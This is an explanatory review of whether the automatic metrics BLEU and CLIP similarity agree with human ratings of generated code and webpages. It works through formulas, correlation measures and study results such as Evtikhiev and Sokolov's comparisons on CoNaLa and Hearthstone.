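# Do BLEU and CLIP Scores Agree with Human Judgements of Generated Code and Webpages?

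## What do BLEU and CLIP similarity compute, and how is agreement with people measured?

Language models can write programs from requests in plain English, and models that also accept images can write a webpage's code from a screenshot. The most direct way to measure the quality of these outputs is to ask human raters, but researchers often use automatic scores instead. Two common ones are BLEU and CLIP similarity. BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos, Ward and Zhu introduced in 2002 for machine translation, measures how many short sequences of words and symbols in an output also occur in a reference. The reference is either a program that a person wrote for the same task or the code of the original webpage. CLIP similarity measures how close a screenshot of the generated page is to a screenshot of the original in the internal representation of CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021.

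Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-Based UI2Code Automation Guided by UI Layout Information*, used both scores to test LayoutCoder, their system for turning screenshots into HTML and CSS, the languages that define a page's content and its look. BLEU's inventors designed it to score translated sentences, and CLIP's makers wanted a model that could match pictures with captions, so whether the scores agree with people about code and webpages is an open empirical question. The question is also hard to define precisely, because "agree" and "people's opinion" can each mean several things.

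### Why researchers use automatic scores

Human rating takes time and money. In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022) wanted to compare 85 sets of model outputs, each with 472 short Python snippets. If each set had come from an independent model, programmers would have had to grade more than 40,000 snippets at least three times each. The team avoided this by building most of the sets from the outputs of five real models, but still needed 16 programmers, who gave about 4.5 grades per snippet. For LayoutCoder, Wu and colleagues asked four people with experience in software or interface design to answer 120 questions each, which took each person about two hours and covered only two systems.

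Crowdsourcing makes raters' time cheaper. *Design2Code* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 484 real webpages that models must reproduce from screenshots, hired raters at $16 an hour but still had them judge only 100 of the pages. By comparison, a team using CLIP to score photo captions could process about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. That speed suits developers who want a score after every training run and won't wait for human raters.

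*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) describes the trade-off between human grades and automatic scores statistically for machine translation. Suppose people grade the outputs of two systems on L inputs. The average difference in grades is an unbiased estimate of the true difference, and its variance is the variance of a single difference divided by L, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many grades. An automatic score can cover every output, so its random error is tiny. But if the score systematically favours one kind of output, adding more outputs doesn't reduce that bias, and a small gap between the systems' scores can be repeatable yet favour the worse system.

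### BLEU

To compute BLEU, a program first cuts both texts into tokens, which for code are names, numbers and symbols. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The reference "return a + b" has four 1-grams (each token by itself) and three 2-grams ("return a", "a +" and "+ b"). For each length n, the n-gram precision pₙ is a fraction:

pₙ = (n-grams of the output that also occur in the reference) ÷ (all n-grams of the output)

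The numerator is "clipped", meaning a repeated n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Clipping lowers the 1-gram precision of the nonsense output "return a a a" from 4/4 to 2/4, because only one of the three a's counts.

BLEU then combines the precisions and corrects for length:

BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … + w_N log p_N)

BP = min(1, exp(1 − r/c))

Here r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output, both in tokens. The standard version uses n-grams up to N = 4 with equal weights of 1/4, which makes the exponential the geometric mean of the four precisions. BP is the brevity penalty, which is needed because a very short output can easily get perfect precision. For example, everything in "return a" also appears in the reference. Long outputs need no separate penalty because each extra token already increases the denominators of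 the precisions.

BLEU with only 1-grams and 2-grams is simple enough to compute by hand. The reference is again "return a + b", and each bracket or comma counts as a token.

| Output | Adds a and b? | p₁ | p₂ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| return a - b | no | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| return sum((a, b)) | yes | 3/9 | 0/8 | 1 | 0 |
| return b + a | yes | 4/4 | 0/3 | 1 | 0 |
| return a | no | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

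The score in the first row is the square root of 3/4 × 1/3, which is one half. Both correct programs get zero, because a geometric mean is zero whenever one of its factors is. BLEU doesn't account for the fact that "b + a" and "a + b" are the same sum when a and b are numbers. Both wrong programs therefore score higher than the correct ones. Real programs are longer than these toy examples, but something similar happens in real outputs. Evtikhiev and Sokolov describe a task that asked for Python code to join the strings 'a', 'b' and 'c'. One model's answer built an unordered set out of the wrong letters, and it scored 48.09 on the usual 0-to-100 scale, which is BLEU multiplied by 100.

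Zero scores are a common problem when short outputs are scored one at a time. If an output matches a seven-token reference except at the fourth token, all four of its 4-grams include the wrong token, so standard BLEU is zero even though the output is nearly perfect. Researchers deal with this by smoothing, which adds small amounts to the counts. One simple scheme adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of each precision for 2-grams and longer. In the toy example, it raises "return sum((a, b))" from 0 to 0.19 and "return a - b" from 0.5 to 0.61, which leaves the two in the wrong order.

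BLEU's inventors designed it to score a whole test set, or corpus, at once. Corpus-level BLEU adds up the numerators and denominators of the precisions over all outputs before dividing, which gives a different number from the average of single scores. If the first two rows of the table were the whole test set, the precisions would be 6/13 and 1/11 and the corpus score about 0.20, whereas the two single scores average 0.25. The difference matters mainly because two papers can both report "BLEU" but have computed different things. BLEU also has variants, such as CodeBLEU, which adds comparisons of program structure to the token overlap.

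### CLIP similarity and CLIPScore

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The usual measure of how close two embeddings u and v lie is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

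Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. They first tried training a network to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly, so they gave CLIP the easier task of matching captions to images. Each training batch contains 32,768 image-caption pairs. The encoders embed every image and caption in the batch, and the program computes the cosine between each image and each caption. Only 32,768 of these more than one billion combinations are true pairs. For each image, the program turns its cosines with all the captions into probabilities, and the loss is high when the true caption gets a low probability. It does the same for each caption across all the images, then averages the two losses and adjusts both encoders to reduce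 the result. This method, called contrastive training, moves the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched ones further apart.

An image's CLIP embedding captures roughly whatever helps to pick out its caption. The training never compares one image with another. Similar images get similar embeddings as a useful by-product, but CLIP was never trained to detect, for example, whether two pages have their menus in the same place.

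Both webpage studies used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, which takes a square image of 224 by 224 pixels, divides it into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and produces a single list of 512 numbers. A screenshot 1,512 pixels wide has to shrink almost sevenfold to fit, so ordinary 16-pixel text ends up a little over two pixels high.

For webpages, CLIP similarity is then the cosine between two image embeddings. If R is the screenshot of the reference page, G the screenshot of the generated page and E_image the image encoder,

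CLIP similarity(R, G) = cos(E_image(R), E_image(G))

Studies prepare screenshots differently. Si and colleagues paint over all the text in each screenshot before resizing it to a square, so their score reflects colours, shapes and arrangement, and separate measures cover the wording. Wu and colleagues mention no such masking. This difference could matter a lot. WebSight VLM-8B, an open model for writing webpages, averages 87.6 (with similarity multiplied by 100) over the 484 pages in the first study and 76.4 over 250 pages sampled from the same benchmark in the second. Differences in the sample and the model's settings may explain part of the gap, but it is safest to compare CLIP similarities only within a single study. They also shouldn't be read as percentages of correctness, because the averages of all the methods that Si and colleagues tested on their main benchmark, from excellent to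 nearly useless, lie between 78.4 and 90.4.

CLIPScore is a different measure with a confusingly similar name. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed it for judging image captions, and they validated it mostly on photographs. It compares an image v with a written description c, using both of CLIP's encoders:

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(E_text(c), E_image(v)), 0)

The CLIPScore formula uses no reference image or reference caption. Its factor of 2.5 makes the scores easier to read by stretching the cosines the team observed between captions and images, which ran from about 0 to about 0.4, over the range from 0 to 1. When human-written captions are available, a second version, RefCLIPScore, averages in the similarity to the closest of them. Applied to webpages, CLIPScore would measure how well a screenshot fits a request such as "a homepage for a bakery", while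 CLIP similarity measures how well it fits one particular bakery's homepage. Many papers call both "CLIP score". Wu and colleagues cite the CLIPScore paper for their metric but define it as the cosine between two screenshots. To tell which metric a study used, a reader has to find the formula, or at least check whether one of the inputs was text.

### What researchers ask raters

"Human judgement" covers quite different questions. For code, the common question is how useful a snippet would be. Evtikhiev and Sokolov had programmers grade each snippet from 0 to 4. A 0 means the snippet is irrelevant to the problem, a 1 means it has some relevant information but writing the solution from scratch would be easier, a 2 means it needs significant changes, a 3 means it needs only a slight change, and a 4 means it solves the problem. Usefulness overlaps with functional correctness, which is whether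 the code does what the request asked and which researchers usually check by running tests. But a function with one wrong symbol may fail every test and still deserve a 3, since a programmer could fix it in seconds.

For webpages, raters usually judge fidelity, meaning how closely the output reproduces its reference. Si and colleagues showed raters an original page and two attempts at copying it, and asked which attempt was closer. Raters were told to compare content first, consider layout only if the two attempts were about equal in content, and consider fonts and colours last. Five people answered each question, and an attempt won only if at least three chose it; otherwise the result was a tie. Wu and colleagues instead had raters score each page from 1 to 5 on layout accuracy, visual fidelity and content alignment, all relative to the reference. Raters also scored how usable the page's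 code would be to a developer, again from 1 to 5.

Raters can also judge quality, meaning how good an output is for its users, regardless of what it resembles. In another part of the *Design2Code* study, people saw an original page and a generated one, without knowing which was which, and said which was better designed. Raters also judged whether the two pages could replace each other, with instructions to say yes if the pages looked roughly alike, had similar content and could serve the same functions.

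BLEU and CLIP similarity both measure resemblance to a reference, so one would expect them to agree more with human ratings of fidelity than with ratings of quality or usefulness. A reported correlation with human judgement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which question the raters answered. The instructions also matter. If Si and colleagues had told raters to put style before content, the same people would probably have chosen different winners from the same pages, which would change the judgements the metrics are compared against.

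### Correlation and pairwise accuracy

Researchers measure how well a metric agrees with people by correlating its scores with human grades of the same outputs. They commonly use three correlation coefficients, all of which range from −1 to 1.

Pearson's r measures how close the points of a scatter plot lie to a straight line. For metric scores xᵢ and human grades yᵢ with averages x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

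Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so that only the order of the scores counts. Kendall's tau also uses only order, but goes through the data pair by pair. If C is the number of pairs that the metric and the people put in the same order, and D the number that they put in opposite orders, then without ties

tau = (C − D) ÷ (C + D)

Pairwise accuracy is the fraction C ÷ (C + D). Without ties, it equals (1 + tau) ÷ 2, so it carries the same information as tau. For example, a tau of 0.4 means that the metric agrees with people on 70% of pairs.

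*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) describes weaknesses of these measures that machine-translation researchers have encountered. A few extreme points can dominate Pearson's r. Kendall's tau, by contrast, ignores the size of the difference between two outputs, so a metric can lose as much for swapping two nearly equal outputs as for ranking a very bad one above a good one. Ties also cause trouble, because people who grade from 0 to 4 very often give the same grade, while most metrics almost never produce exactly equal scores. Researchers have proposed several variants of tau and of pairwise accuracy to handle this. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) notes that the problem mostly disappears when whole systems are compared, because averages over many outputs are rarely equal.

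Pairwise accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a baseline. Random guessing gives 50%, but a fixed rule that ignores the outputs may do far better. If people prefer the newer model's output in 80% of a study's pairs, the rule "always pick the newer model" is 80% accurate, and a metric with 78% accuracy is no improvement. The accuracy of always giving the most common answer is called the majority-class baseline. This baseline can be high for webpages. Si and colleagues compared every method with a single weaker one, Gemini Pro Vision, and GPT-4o with a plain prompt won or tied 96 of its 100 comparisons. Any score that always ranked GPT-4o higher would have contradicted the raters in at most four cases.

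Simple properties of the outputs, such as length, can also serve as baselines. Hessel and colleagues tested caption metrics on pairs in which a person had written one caption and a program the other. Choosing between the captions by length alone matched the raters' preference in 63.6% of pairs.

### Whole models and single outputs

Researchers compute agreement at two levels, and the results can differ widely. For system-level agreement, they average each model's human grades and metric scores over all its outputs, then compare how the two averages rank the models. For item-level agreement, they compare the grades and scores of single outputs, usually from different models on the same task. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) uses a typical item-level method, computing Kendall's tau among the competing translations of each sentence and then averaging the taus over all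 sentences.

In the following invented table, three models each attempt four tasks. Each cell gives a human grade from 0 to 4, then a metric score from 0 to 100.

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 / 90 | 2 / 50 | 0 / 10 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 3 / 40 | 1 / 45 | 2 / 50 | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | 3 / 50 | 2 / 55 | 1 / 60 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 2 / 60 | 3 / 50 | 4 / 40 | 0 of 3 |
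| Average | 3.0 / 60 | 2.0 / 50 | 1.75 / 40 | 3 of 3 |

On average scores, the metric ranks A above B above C, just as people do, so Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau are both 1, and Pearson's r is 0.94. Within tasks, it gets only 4 of the 12 comparisons right, which is worse than chance, and the average tau is −0.33. Someone could therefore use this metric to choose the best model, but would pick the worst of the three answers if they used it on task 3.

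The metric still ranks the models correctly because it is right by a wide margin on task 1, while its mistakes on the other tasks are small in points and largely cancel out. Task 1 also shows how much an outlier can change Pearson's r. Across all twelve outputs, r is 0.51, which looks like reasonable agreement, but without task 1 it is −0.58.

Pooling outputs from different tasks has a second problem. Some tasks are easier than others, and on an easy task the grades and the metric scores may both be high for every model. This raises the pooled correlation even if the metric can't distinguish good answers from bad ones within any task. DiIanni and Deutsch demonstrate this with data from a 2024 machine-translation contest. One metric in the contest used only the source text, so it gave every translation of a sentence the same score. Its pooled Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.262,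 compared with 0.149 for BLEU. When they computed correlations sentence by sentence and averaged them, the source-only metric's correlation fell to 0, as it should, and BLEU's rose to 0.196.

Agreement usually looks better at system level, and *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic text evaluation, describes this as a recurring observation. Averaging over hundreds of outputs removes most of a metric's random errors and leaves its systematic ones. But system-level figures rest on few data points, since five models make only ten pairs. In *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), a study on Indian languages, BLEU and most other metrics reached a perfect system-level tau of 1.00. For the separate tasks, every tau in the study is 1.00, 0.33 or −0.33, which are values that comparing just three systems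 would produce. If there were only three, a metric that ordered them at random would reach 1.00 one time in six. Hessel and colleagues raised a similar concern about a standard test for caption metrics, which includes only 12 systems.

Item-level agreement matters even to someone who cares only about ranking models. Gao and colleagues combine a small set of human grades with metric scores for a much larger set of outputs, using the human grades to correct the metric's bias. How much grading this saves depends on how closely, item by item, the gap between two systems' metric scores correlates with the gap between their human grades. The share of grades saved is about the square of that correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 saves roughly a quarter of the grading, while 0.2 saves 4%, which would hardly justify the effort.

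### Spread of quality and agreement among raters

A correlation describes a metric together with a particular set of outputs. Suppose, for the sake of a calculation, that a metric's score is the true quality of an output plus random noise. Then

r = √(variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise))

If the outputs vary in quality twice as much as the metric's noise, measured in standard deviations, r is 0.89. If they vary only half as much as the noise, r falls to 0.45, even though the metric itself has not changed. Conversely, adding one very poor model to a comparison will raise almost any metric's correlation, since nearly any metric can distinguish a very poor model from a decent one.

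The two datasets of Evtikhiev and Sokolov differ in how widely the models' human grades are spread. On the first, which contains Python one-liners, five models earned average grades from 8.7 to 59.9 (rescaled to 0–100). On the second, which contains Python classes for cards of the game Hearthstone, two models earned 65.5 and 68.2, and the graders could not separate them with 95% confidence. All six metrics tested disagreed with the graders more often on the second dataset. The team suggests that this is because the two models are so close, which seems likely, although the datasets also differ in the length and kind of code. A correlation measured on very unequal models probably overstates how well a metric would agree with people when comparing today's best models.

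The other thing that limits a correlation is disagreement among the raters. A common measure of how far they agree is Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Si and colleagues found a kappa of 0.46 for which of two pages was closer to the original, 0.32 for whether two pages could replace each other, and 0.26 for which was better designed. Agreement was therefore weakest on the question that depended most on taste. If answers to a yes-or-no question split evenly, a kappa of 0.26 means that two raters picked at random give the same answer 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A metric that matched single raters at that rate would be doing as well as another person, even though 63% is far below 100%.

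Collecting more grades per output helps, and psychometrics has formulas for how much. If ρ is the correlation between two single raters, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

and even a metric that knew the true quality could not correlate with that average more strongly than the square root of the reliability. With ρ = 0.3, an invented but not outlandish figure, this ceiling is 0.55 for one rater, 0.83 for five and 0.93 for fifteen. Evtikhiev and Sokolov cite a recommendation from machine translation of at least 15 grades per item for stable item-level results. They had four to five, and for that reason analysed only whole models.

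The fairest benchmark for a metric is a human rater put through the same test, for instance by checking how well one person's grades predict everyone else's. DiIanni and Deutsch took a 2023 translation contest in which people had graded the same English-to-German translations three times, and treated the second and third rounds of grades as if they were metrics. Under a widely used variant of pairwise accuracy, the human grades ranked only fifth and eighth, behind several automatic metrics. Under the measure DiIanni and Deutsch propose, a Pearson correlation over differences between translations of the same sentence, the human grades ranked first and second. Assuming people judge translations better than programs do, the first ranking is misleading because that variant of pairwise accuracy gives small differences between near-equal translations as much weight as large ones.

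## Does BLEU rank code generators as programmers rank them?

Translating code from one programming language into another is probably the coding task closest to what BLEU's inventors had in mind. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, collected 34,209 methods (short named blocks of code) that developers of nine open-source projects had written in Java and later ported to C#. Three translation systems of the time translated the same Java methods into C#, and the developers' C# served as the reference. A programmer with more than eight years' experience graded 375 randomly chosen translations from each system. A 4 meant the translation did exactly what the reference did, a 3 meant it was wrong but worth fixing, and a 0 meant it was useless.

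Spearman's rho between BLEU and the grades was 0.52, 0.57 and 0.66 for the three systems. Evtikhiev and Sokolov quote the average, 0.583, and Tran and colleagues call the relation weak. "Moderate" might be fairer, but we can learn little from it about how well BLEU ranks systems, because each rho covers only one system's translations. Each rho also pools easy and hard methods, which probably inflates it. Only one person graded the translations, so we don't know how closely a second programmer's grades would have matched.

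BLEU is only loosely related to the grades of individual translations. Those with a BLEU of 0.75 got grades from 1 to 4. One translation got a 4 with a BLEU of only 0.4 because it used a different kind of loop from the reference to do the same job. Its score was also low partly because the scoring program treated "IsSimilar(" as one token in the translation but as two in the reference, which had a space before the bracket. A better tokenizer would fix that, but not the mismatch between the loops. Another translation had a curly brace in the wrong place and didn't compile, but its BLEU was 0.67.

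Tran and colleagues also tested whether BLEU can compare systems. BLEU counts matching n-grams wherever they occur, so cutting an output where it departs from the reference and shuffling the pieces loses no matches. Against the reference "A B C D", for example, the outputs "A B E C D" and "C D E A B" get the same score. The team shuffled one system's translations this way. Average BLEU stayed the same, while the average grade fell from 0.88 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one step on the five-step scale. This proves that outputs with equal BLEU scores can differ greatly in quality. It doesn't show how often that happens in practice, since a real system would hardly ever write a line that begins "public bool } String name )", as one of the shuffled methods does.

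### Two models with the same BLEU score

Evtikhiev and Sokolov found a similar case among real models. Their main dataset, CoNaLa, has 472 test questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, most of which can be answered with a single line of Python. They compared five models: a simple baseline, three versions of a research model named tranX, and Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. The tranX version tranx-annot was trained only on CoNaLa's training examples. Best-tranx was also trained on a much larger set of automatically collected examples, and best-tranx-rerank added a step that reorders candidate answers to pick a better one. Codex had no special training for CoNaLa, and its prompt included just three examples.

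The study scored all five with six metrics. BLEU and three others compare text, and *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2024) defines those three. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. METEOR matches single tokens and lowers the score when the matches are scattered. ChrF works like BLEU but on runs of usually one to six characters, and also checks how much of the reference the output covers. The other two, CodeBLEU and RUBY, add comparisons of program structure.

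The programmers' grades in this table are rescaled from 0–4 to 0–100.

| | Baseline | tranx-annot | best-tranx | best-tranx-rerank | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 8.74 | 26.69 | 35.22 | 40.10 | 59.85 |
| BLEU | 12.37 | 28.58 | 31.48 | 33.14 | 33.04 |
| ROUGE-L | 36.51 | 49.22 | 51.47 | 52.83 | 56.52 |
| METEOR | 28.43 | 44.03 | 46.55 | 48.32 | 50.66 |
| ChrF | 17.51 | 28.30 | 31.14 | 32.67 | 42.84 |
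| CodeBLEU | 30.97 | 33.02 | 34.07 | 34.33 | 46.58 |
| RUBY | 43.32 | 43.52 | 44.81 | 46.26 | 57.70 |

BLEU gives almost no basis for choosing between best-tranx-rerank and Codex, which score 33.14 and 33.04. The programmers rated Codex much higher, at 59.85 against 40.10, or 2.4 against 1.6 on the original scale. A typical answer from best-tranx-rerank was between "easier to write from scratch" and "needs significant changes", while one from Codex was useful and sometimes needed only a small fix.

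BLEU looks better than this on simple rank agreement. It puts nine of the ten pairs of models in the same order as the human grades, for a Kendall's tau of 0.8, and the other five metrics get all ten. But most of BLEU's range separates the baseline from the other models. The grades rise by 33 points from tranx-annot to Codex, while BLEU rises by 4.5. Pearson's r across the five models, calculated from the table, is 0.85 for BLEU and above 0.99 for ChrF, though five points are very few for a correlation.

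Evtikhiev and Sokolov don't explain why BLEU underrates Codex. The most likely reason is that the tranX models were trained on thousands of CoNaLa answers and could learn the reference writers' habits, such as which of several equivalent functions they tended to call, while Codex generated code in its own style. If that is right, the problem is worse for today's general-purpose models, which usually answer benchmark questions without training on that benchmark's references.

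### How a wrong answer scores 48

BLEU also gives surprisingly high scores to some useless answers. One is the wrong answer from the previous section, `set(['a','b','b'])`, which built a set when the task was to join three strings. The study's scoring program treats every bracket, comma and quotation mark as a token, so this answer has 16 tokens. Twelve are punctuation, and all twelve match the reference. The letter a and one of the two b's also match, because the request contained the list of letters. Only "set" and the second b don't count, so the 1-gram precision is 14/16. The precisions for 2-, 3- and 4-grams are 12/15, 10/14 and 8/13, and the geometric mean of all four is 0.74. The reference has 23 tokens, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 23/16), or 0.65, and the BLEU score is 0.74 × 0.65, or 0.48.

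The answer omits "join", the important word in the reference. BLEU doesn't directly penalise leaving out a particular word, because its precisions cover only the n-grams in the output. An omission lowers the score only by making the output shorter, and BLEU gives "join", one of 23 tokens, no more weight than a comma.

Evtikhiev and Sokolov use this example to question whether averaging BLEU makes sense. Suppose every answer from model A is like this one and scores 50. Half of model B's answers are perfect and score 100, and the other half score 0. Both models average 50, but a programmer would much prefer model B, because half of its answers are ready to use and none of model A's are.

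### Testing thousands of pairs of models

Ten pairs of models are too few to say how often a metric goes wrong. To get more, Evtikhiev and Sokolov built synthetic models. They replaced each of a model's worst-graded snippets with the best-graded snippet that any model had produced for the same task. They did this for 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of the snippets, and made worse versions by replacing the best-graded snippets with the worst-graded ones for the same tasks. After they removed duplicates, the real and synthetic CoNaLa models formed 3,321 pairs.

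The team compared each pair of models with a paired bootstrap test, which draws 472 tasks at random from the 472, allowing repeats, and recomputes both models' scores on the draw. This is repeated 1,000 times. If one model scores higher in at least 95% of the draws, it counts as better. Otherwise, the difference is not significant. The team ran the test once on a metric's scores and once on the human grades. They counted any mismatch between the two results as a disagreement, whether the metric favored the wrong model, showed a difference where the grades showed none, or missed one that the grades showed.

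The next table gives the share of pairs with a disagreement. The middle columns group the pairs by the size of the gap in the metric's scores and include only pairs where that gap is significant.

| Metric | Gap under 2 | 2 to 5 | 5 to 10 | Over 10 | No significant gap | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChrF | 5.2% | 16.2% | 2.8% | 0% | 64.7% | 8.49% |
| ROUGE-L | 6.7% | 12.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 72.0% | 10.69% |
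| METEOR | 4.7% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 0% | 81.5% | 14.18% |
| CodeBLEU | 6.0% | 9.4% | 5.8% | 0% | 80.9% | 16.53% |
| BLEU | 2.7% | 15.1% | 12.0% | 0.6% | 85.5% | 17.95% |
| RUBY | 6.6% | 21.0% | 4.7% | 0% | 85.9% | 19.21% |

ChrF disagrees with the programmers about half as often as BLEU. RUBY does slightly worse than BLEU overall, but BLEU does worst when the score gap exceeds five points, a difference that a reader would normally trust. BLEU is also the only metric that disagrees with the programmers when the gap is more than ten points.

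Most of the disagreements with the programmers come from pairs that the metric couldn't separate. For BLEU, these are only 427 of the 3,321 pairs but account for about 365 of the 596 disagreements. Without such pairs, the disagreement rate is 8% for BLEU and 4.5% for ChrF.

Some of this comes from how the team built the synthetic models. If a copy of a model has 1% of its snippets improved, about five snippets differ, and the team chose each replacement because it had a higher grade. The original can tie with the copy only if a random sample of 472 snippets, drawn with replacement, misses all five, which has a probability of (467/472)^472, or about 0.7%. The copy therefore scores significantly better on human grades, even though five snippets can move its average by at most about one point out of 100. Five changed snippets can easily move BLEU in either direction, so BLEU will often show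 no significant difference. The study counts that as an error, though hardly anyone would care if a metric missed so small an improvement.

Pairs like this are common. One real model and its 16 altered copies form 136 pairs, so the five families form 680, about a fifth of the total before duplicates were removed. Evtikhiev and Sokolov don't report how many of these were among BLEU's undecided pairs, so the 17.95% is hard to interpret as an error rate for real comparisons. The same design probably also explains why BLEU disagrees on only 2.7% of pairs with a significant gap under two points. A gap that small is most likely to be significant when two models share nearly all their outputs, and for those pairs the design almost fixes the human verdict in advance.

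The pairs aren't independent evidence either. BLEU fails to separate two real models, Codex and best-tranx-rerank, but the 17 versions of each produce up to 289 pairs, and many of those may repeat the same mistake. The swaps also rely on the same grades that later serve as the truth. With only about 4.5 grades per snippet, some of the "best" snippets were graded highly by chance, so the study probably exaggerates how much better the improved copies are. These problems apply to all six metrics, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

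### How big a gap in scores means anything

Papers on code generation have often claimed progress from small gains in BLEU. Evtikhiev and Sokolov give a rise from 29 to 30 as an example. Such a claim may be wrong because the gain depends on which tasks happened to be in the test set, or because programmers wouldn't recognise a real gain in BLEU as an improvement.

The bootstrap test on BLEU alone checks whether a gap in scores could be due to the choice of tasks. On CoNaLa, the difference was significant for only a third of the pairs with a BLEU gap under two points. It was significant for 94.6% of pairs with a gap between two and five points, just short of the 95% the team wanted, and for all pairs with a gap above five points. The gap needed for significance depends on the size of the test set. BLEU's 95% confidence interval for Codex is about 3 points either way on CoNaLa's 472 tasks,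 while the intervals are about 6 points either way on the study's other dataset, which has 66 tasks.

Evtikhiev and Sokolov recommend relying on a metric to reflect programmers' judgement on CoNaLa only when two models' scores differ by at least five points, because no metric matched the human verdict 95% of the time for smaller gaps. BLEU needs a gap of more than ten points to meet that standard, since it still disagrees with programmers 12% of the time when the gap is between five and ten. ChrF, ROUGE-L and RUBY meet it from five points. By this standard, every BLEU difference among the three tranX models is too small to rely on, even though BLEU happens to rank them correctly.

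The other dataset, Hearthstone, requires longer code. For each of the 66 test tasks, the model has to write the Python class that implements one of the game's cards in a simulator. Four programmers graded every output. Only two models were available, NL2Code and GCNN, and the team trained GCNN for 30 rounds instead of the default 1,000 because full training would have taken too much computing power. NL2Code's BLEU score was significantly higher than GCNN's, at 74.52 to 69.20, but the programmers' grades were too close to show which model was better.

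| Metric | Disagreement, all 435 pairs | Disagreement where the metric found a significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 20.9% | 2% |
| ChrF | 28.3% | 10% |
| RUBY | 33.6% | 4% |
| METEOR | 42.1% | 17% |
| BLEU | 45.1% | 22% |
| CodeBLEU | 62.5% | 6% |

The percentages in the last column are calculated from the study's counts, and they are more favourable to CodeBLEU than its total is. CodeBLEU has the most disagreements overall, but 267 of its 272 are among the 356 pairs, out of 435, where its scores showed no significant gap. When CodeBLEU did score one model significantly higher, the programmers nearly always agreed. BLEU did so much more often, in 269 pairs, but the programmers' grades didn't support the result in about 60 of them. On this dataset, CodeBLEU is the better choice for a researcher who wants to avoid false claims of progress.

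Evtikhiev and Sokolov conclude that a two-point gap is enough on Hearthstone to call one model better. Their counts support this for ROUGE-L, ChrF, CodeBLEU and RUBY but not for BLEU, which disagrees with the programmers on 24% of pairs with a gap of two to four points and 27% of pairs with a larger one. A larger BLEU gap does not improve agreement here, probably because NL2Code's original five-point lead carries over to most of its copies. The Hearthstone result depends heavily on that one comparison because only two of the models are real. Applying either the two-point or the five-point rule to a different dataset would be a mistake.

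### Agreement on single snippets

Evtikhiev and Sokolov did not analyse single snippets because they had too few grades for each. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, later used the same grades to calculate item-level correlations. On CoNaLa, Kendall's tau was 0.29 for BLEU, 0.44 for ROUGE-L and 0.47 for ChrF++, a variant of ChrF that also counts whole tokens. CodeBLEU had the lowest, at 0.23. The sparse grades lower all of these correlations, but since they affect every metric, the order is probably about right. It also broadly matches the order for whole models.

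The Hearthstone correlations are higher, at 0.47 for BLEU and 0.61 for ChrF++, even though BLEU was so unreliable for comparing whole models there. The calculation pools easy and hard cards, which probably inflates these figures.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how well the graders agreed with one another. The average kappa between two graders was 0.26 on CoNaLa and 0.31 on Hearthstone. This version of kappa counts grades of 3 and 4 as a complete disagreement, so it overstates how much the graders differed. Still, some of the mismatch between BLEU and the grades must come from disagreement among the graders.

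Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, asked 49 professional programmers to rate how useful generated functions would be as a starting point. The functions were solutions by Codex and CodeGen, another early code model, to 60 problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises with tests. BLEU's Pearson correlation with the usefulness ratings was 0.36, the lowest of the metrics in the study. Whether the code passed its tests correlated much more strongly with the ratings, at 0.62.

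Similarity to the reference captured some information that the tests missed. Programmers rated 42% of the functions that failed their tests as at least somewhat useful, and their ratings of usefulness closely tracked their ratings of the effort needed to fix the code, with a correlation of 0.94. Edit similarity, which measures how few single-character changes would turn the output into the reference, had a correlation of 0.48 with the effort ratings. All of these metrics might have done better on an ordinary sample. The team chose two thirds of the problems because test results and edit similarity disagreed on them, but such cases made up only about 30% of the benchmark for the largest model.

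### Evidence from newer models

The generators discussed so far are all far weaker than today's. The best of them, Codex, averaged about 60 out of 100 on one-line tasks, so the rankings above don't show which current model is better. The findings about BLEU may still hold, but few studies have compared BLEU scores with human grades of code from recent models.

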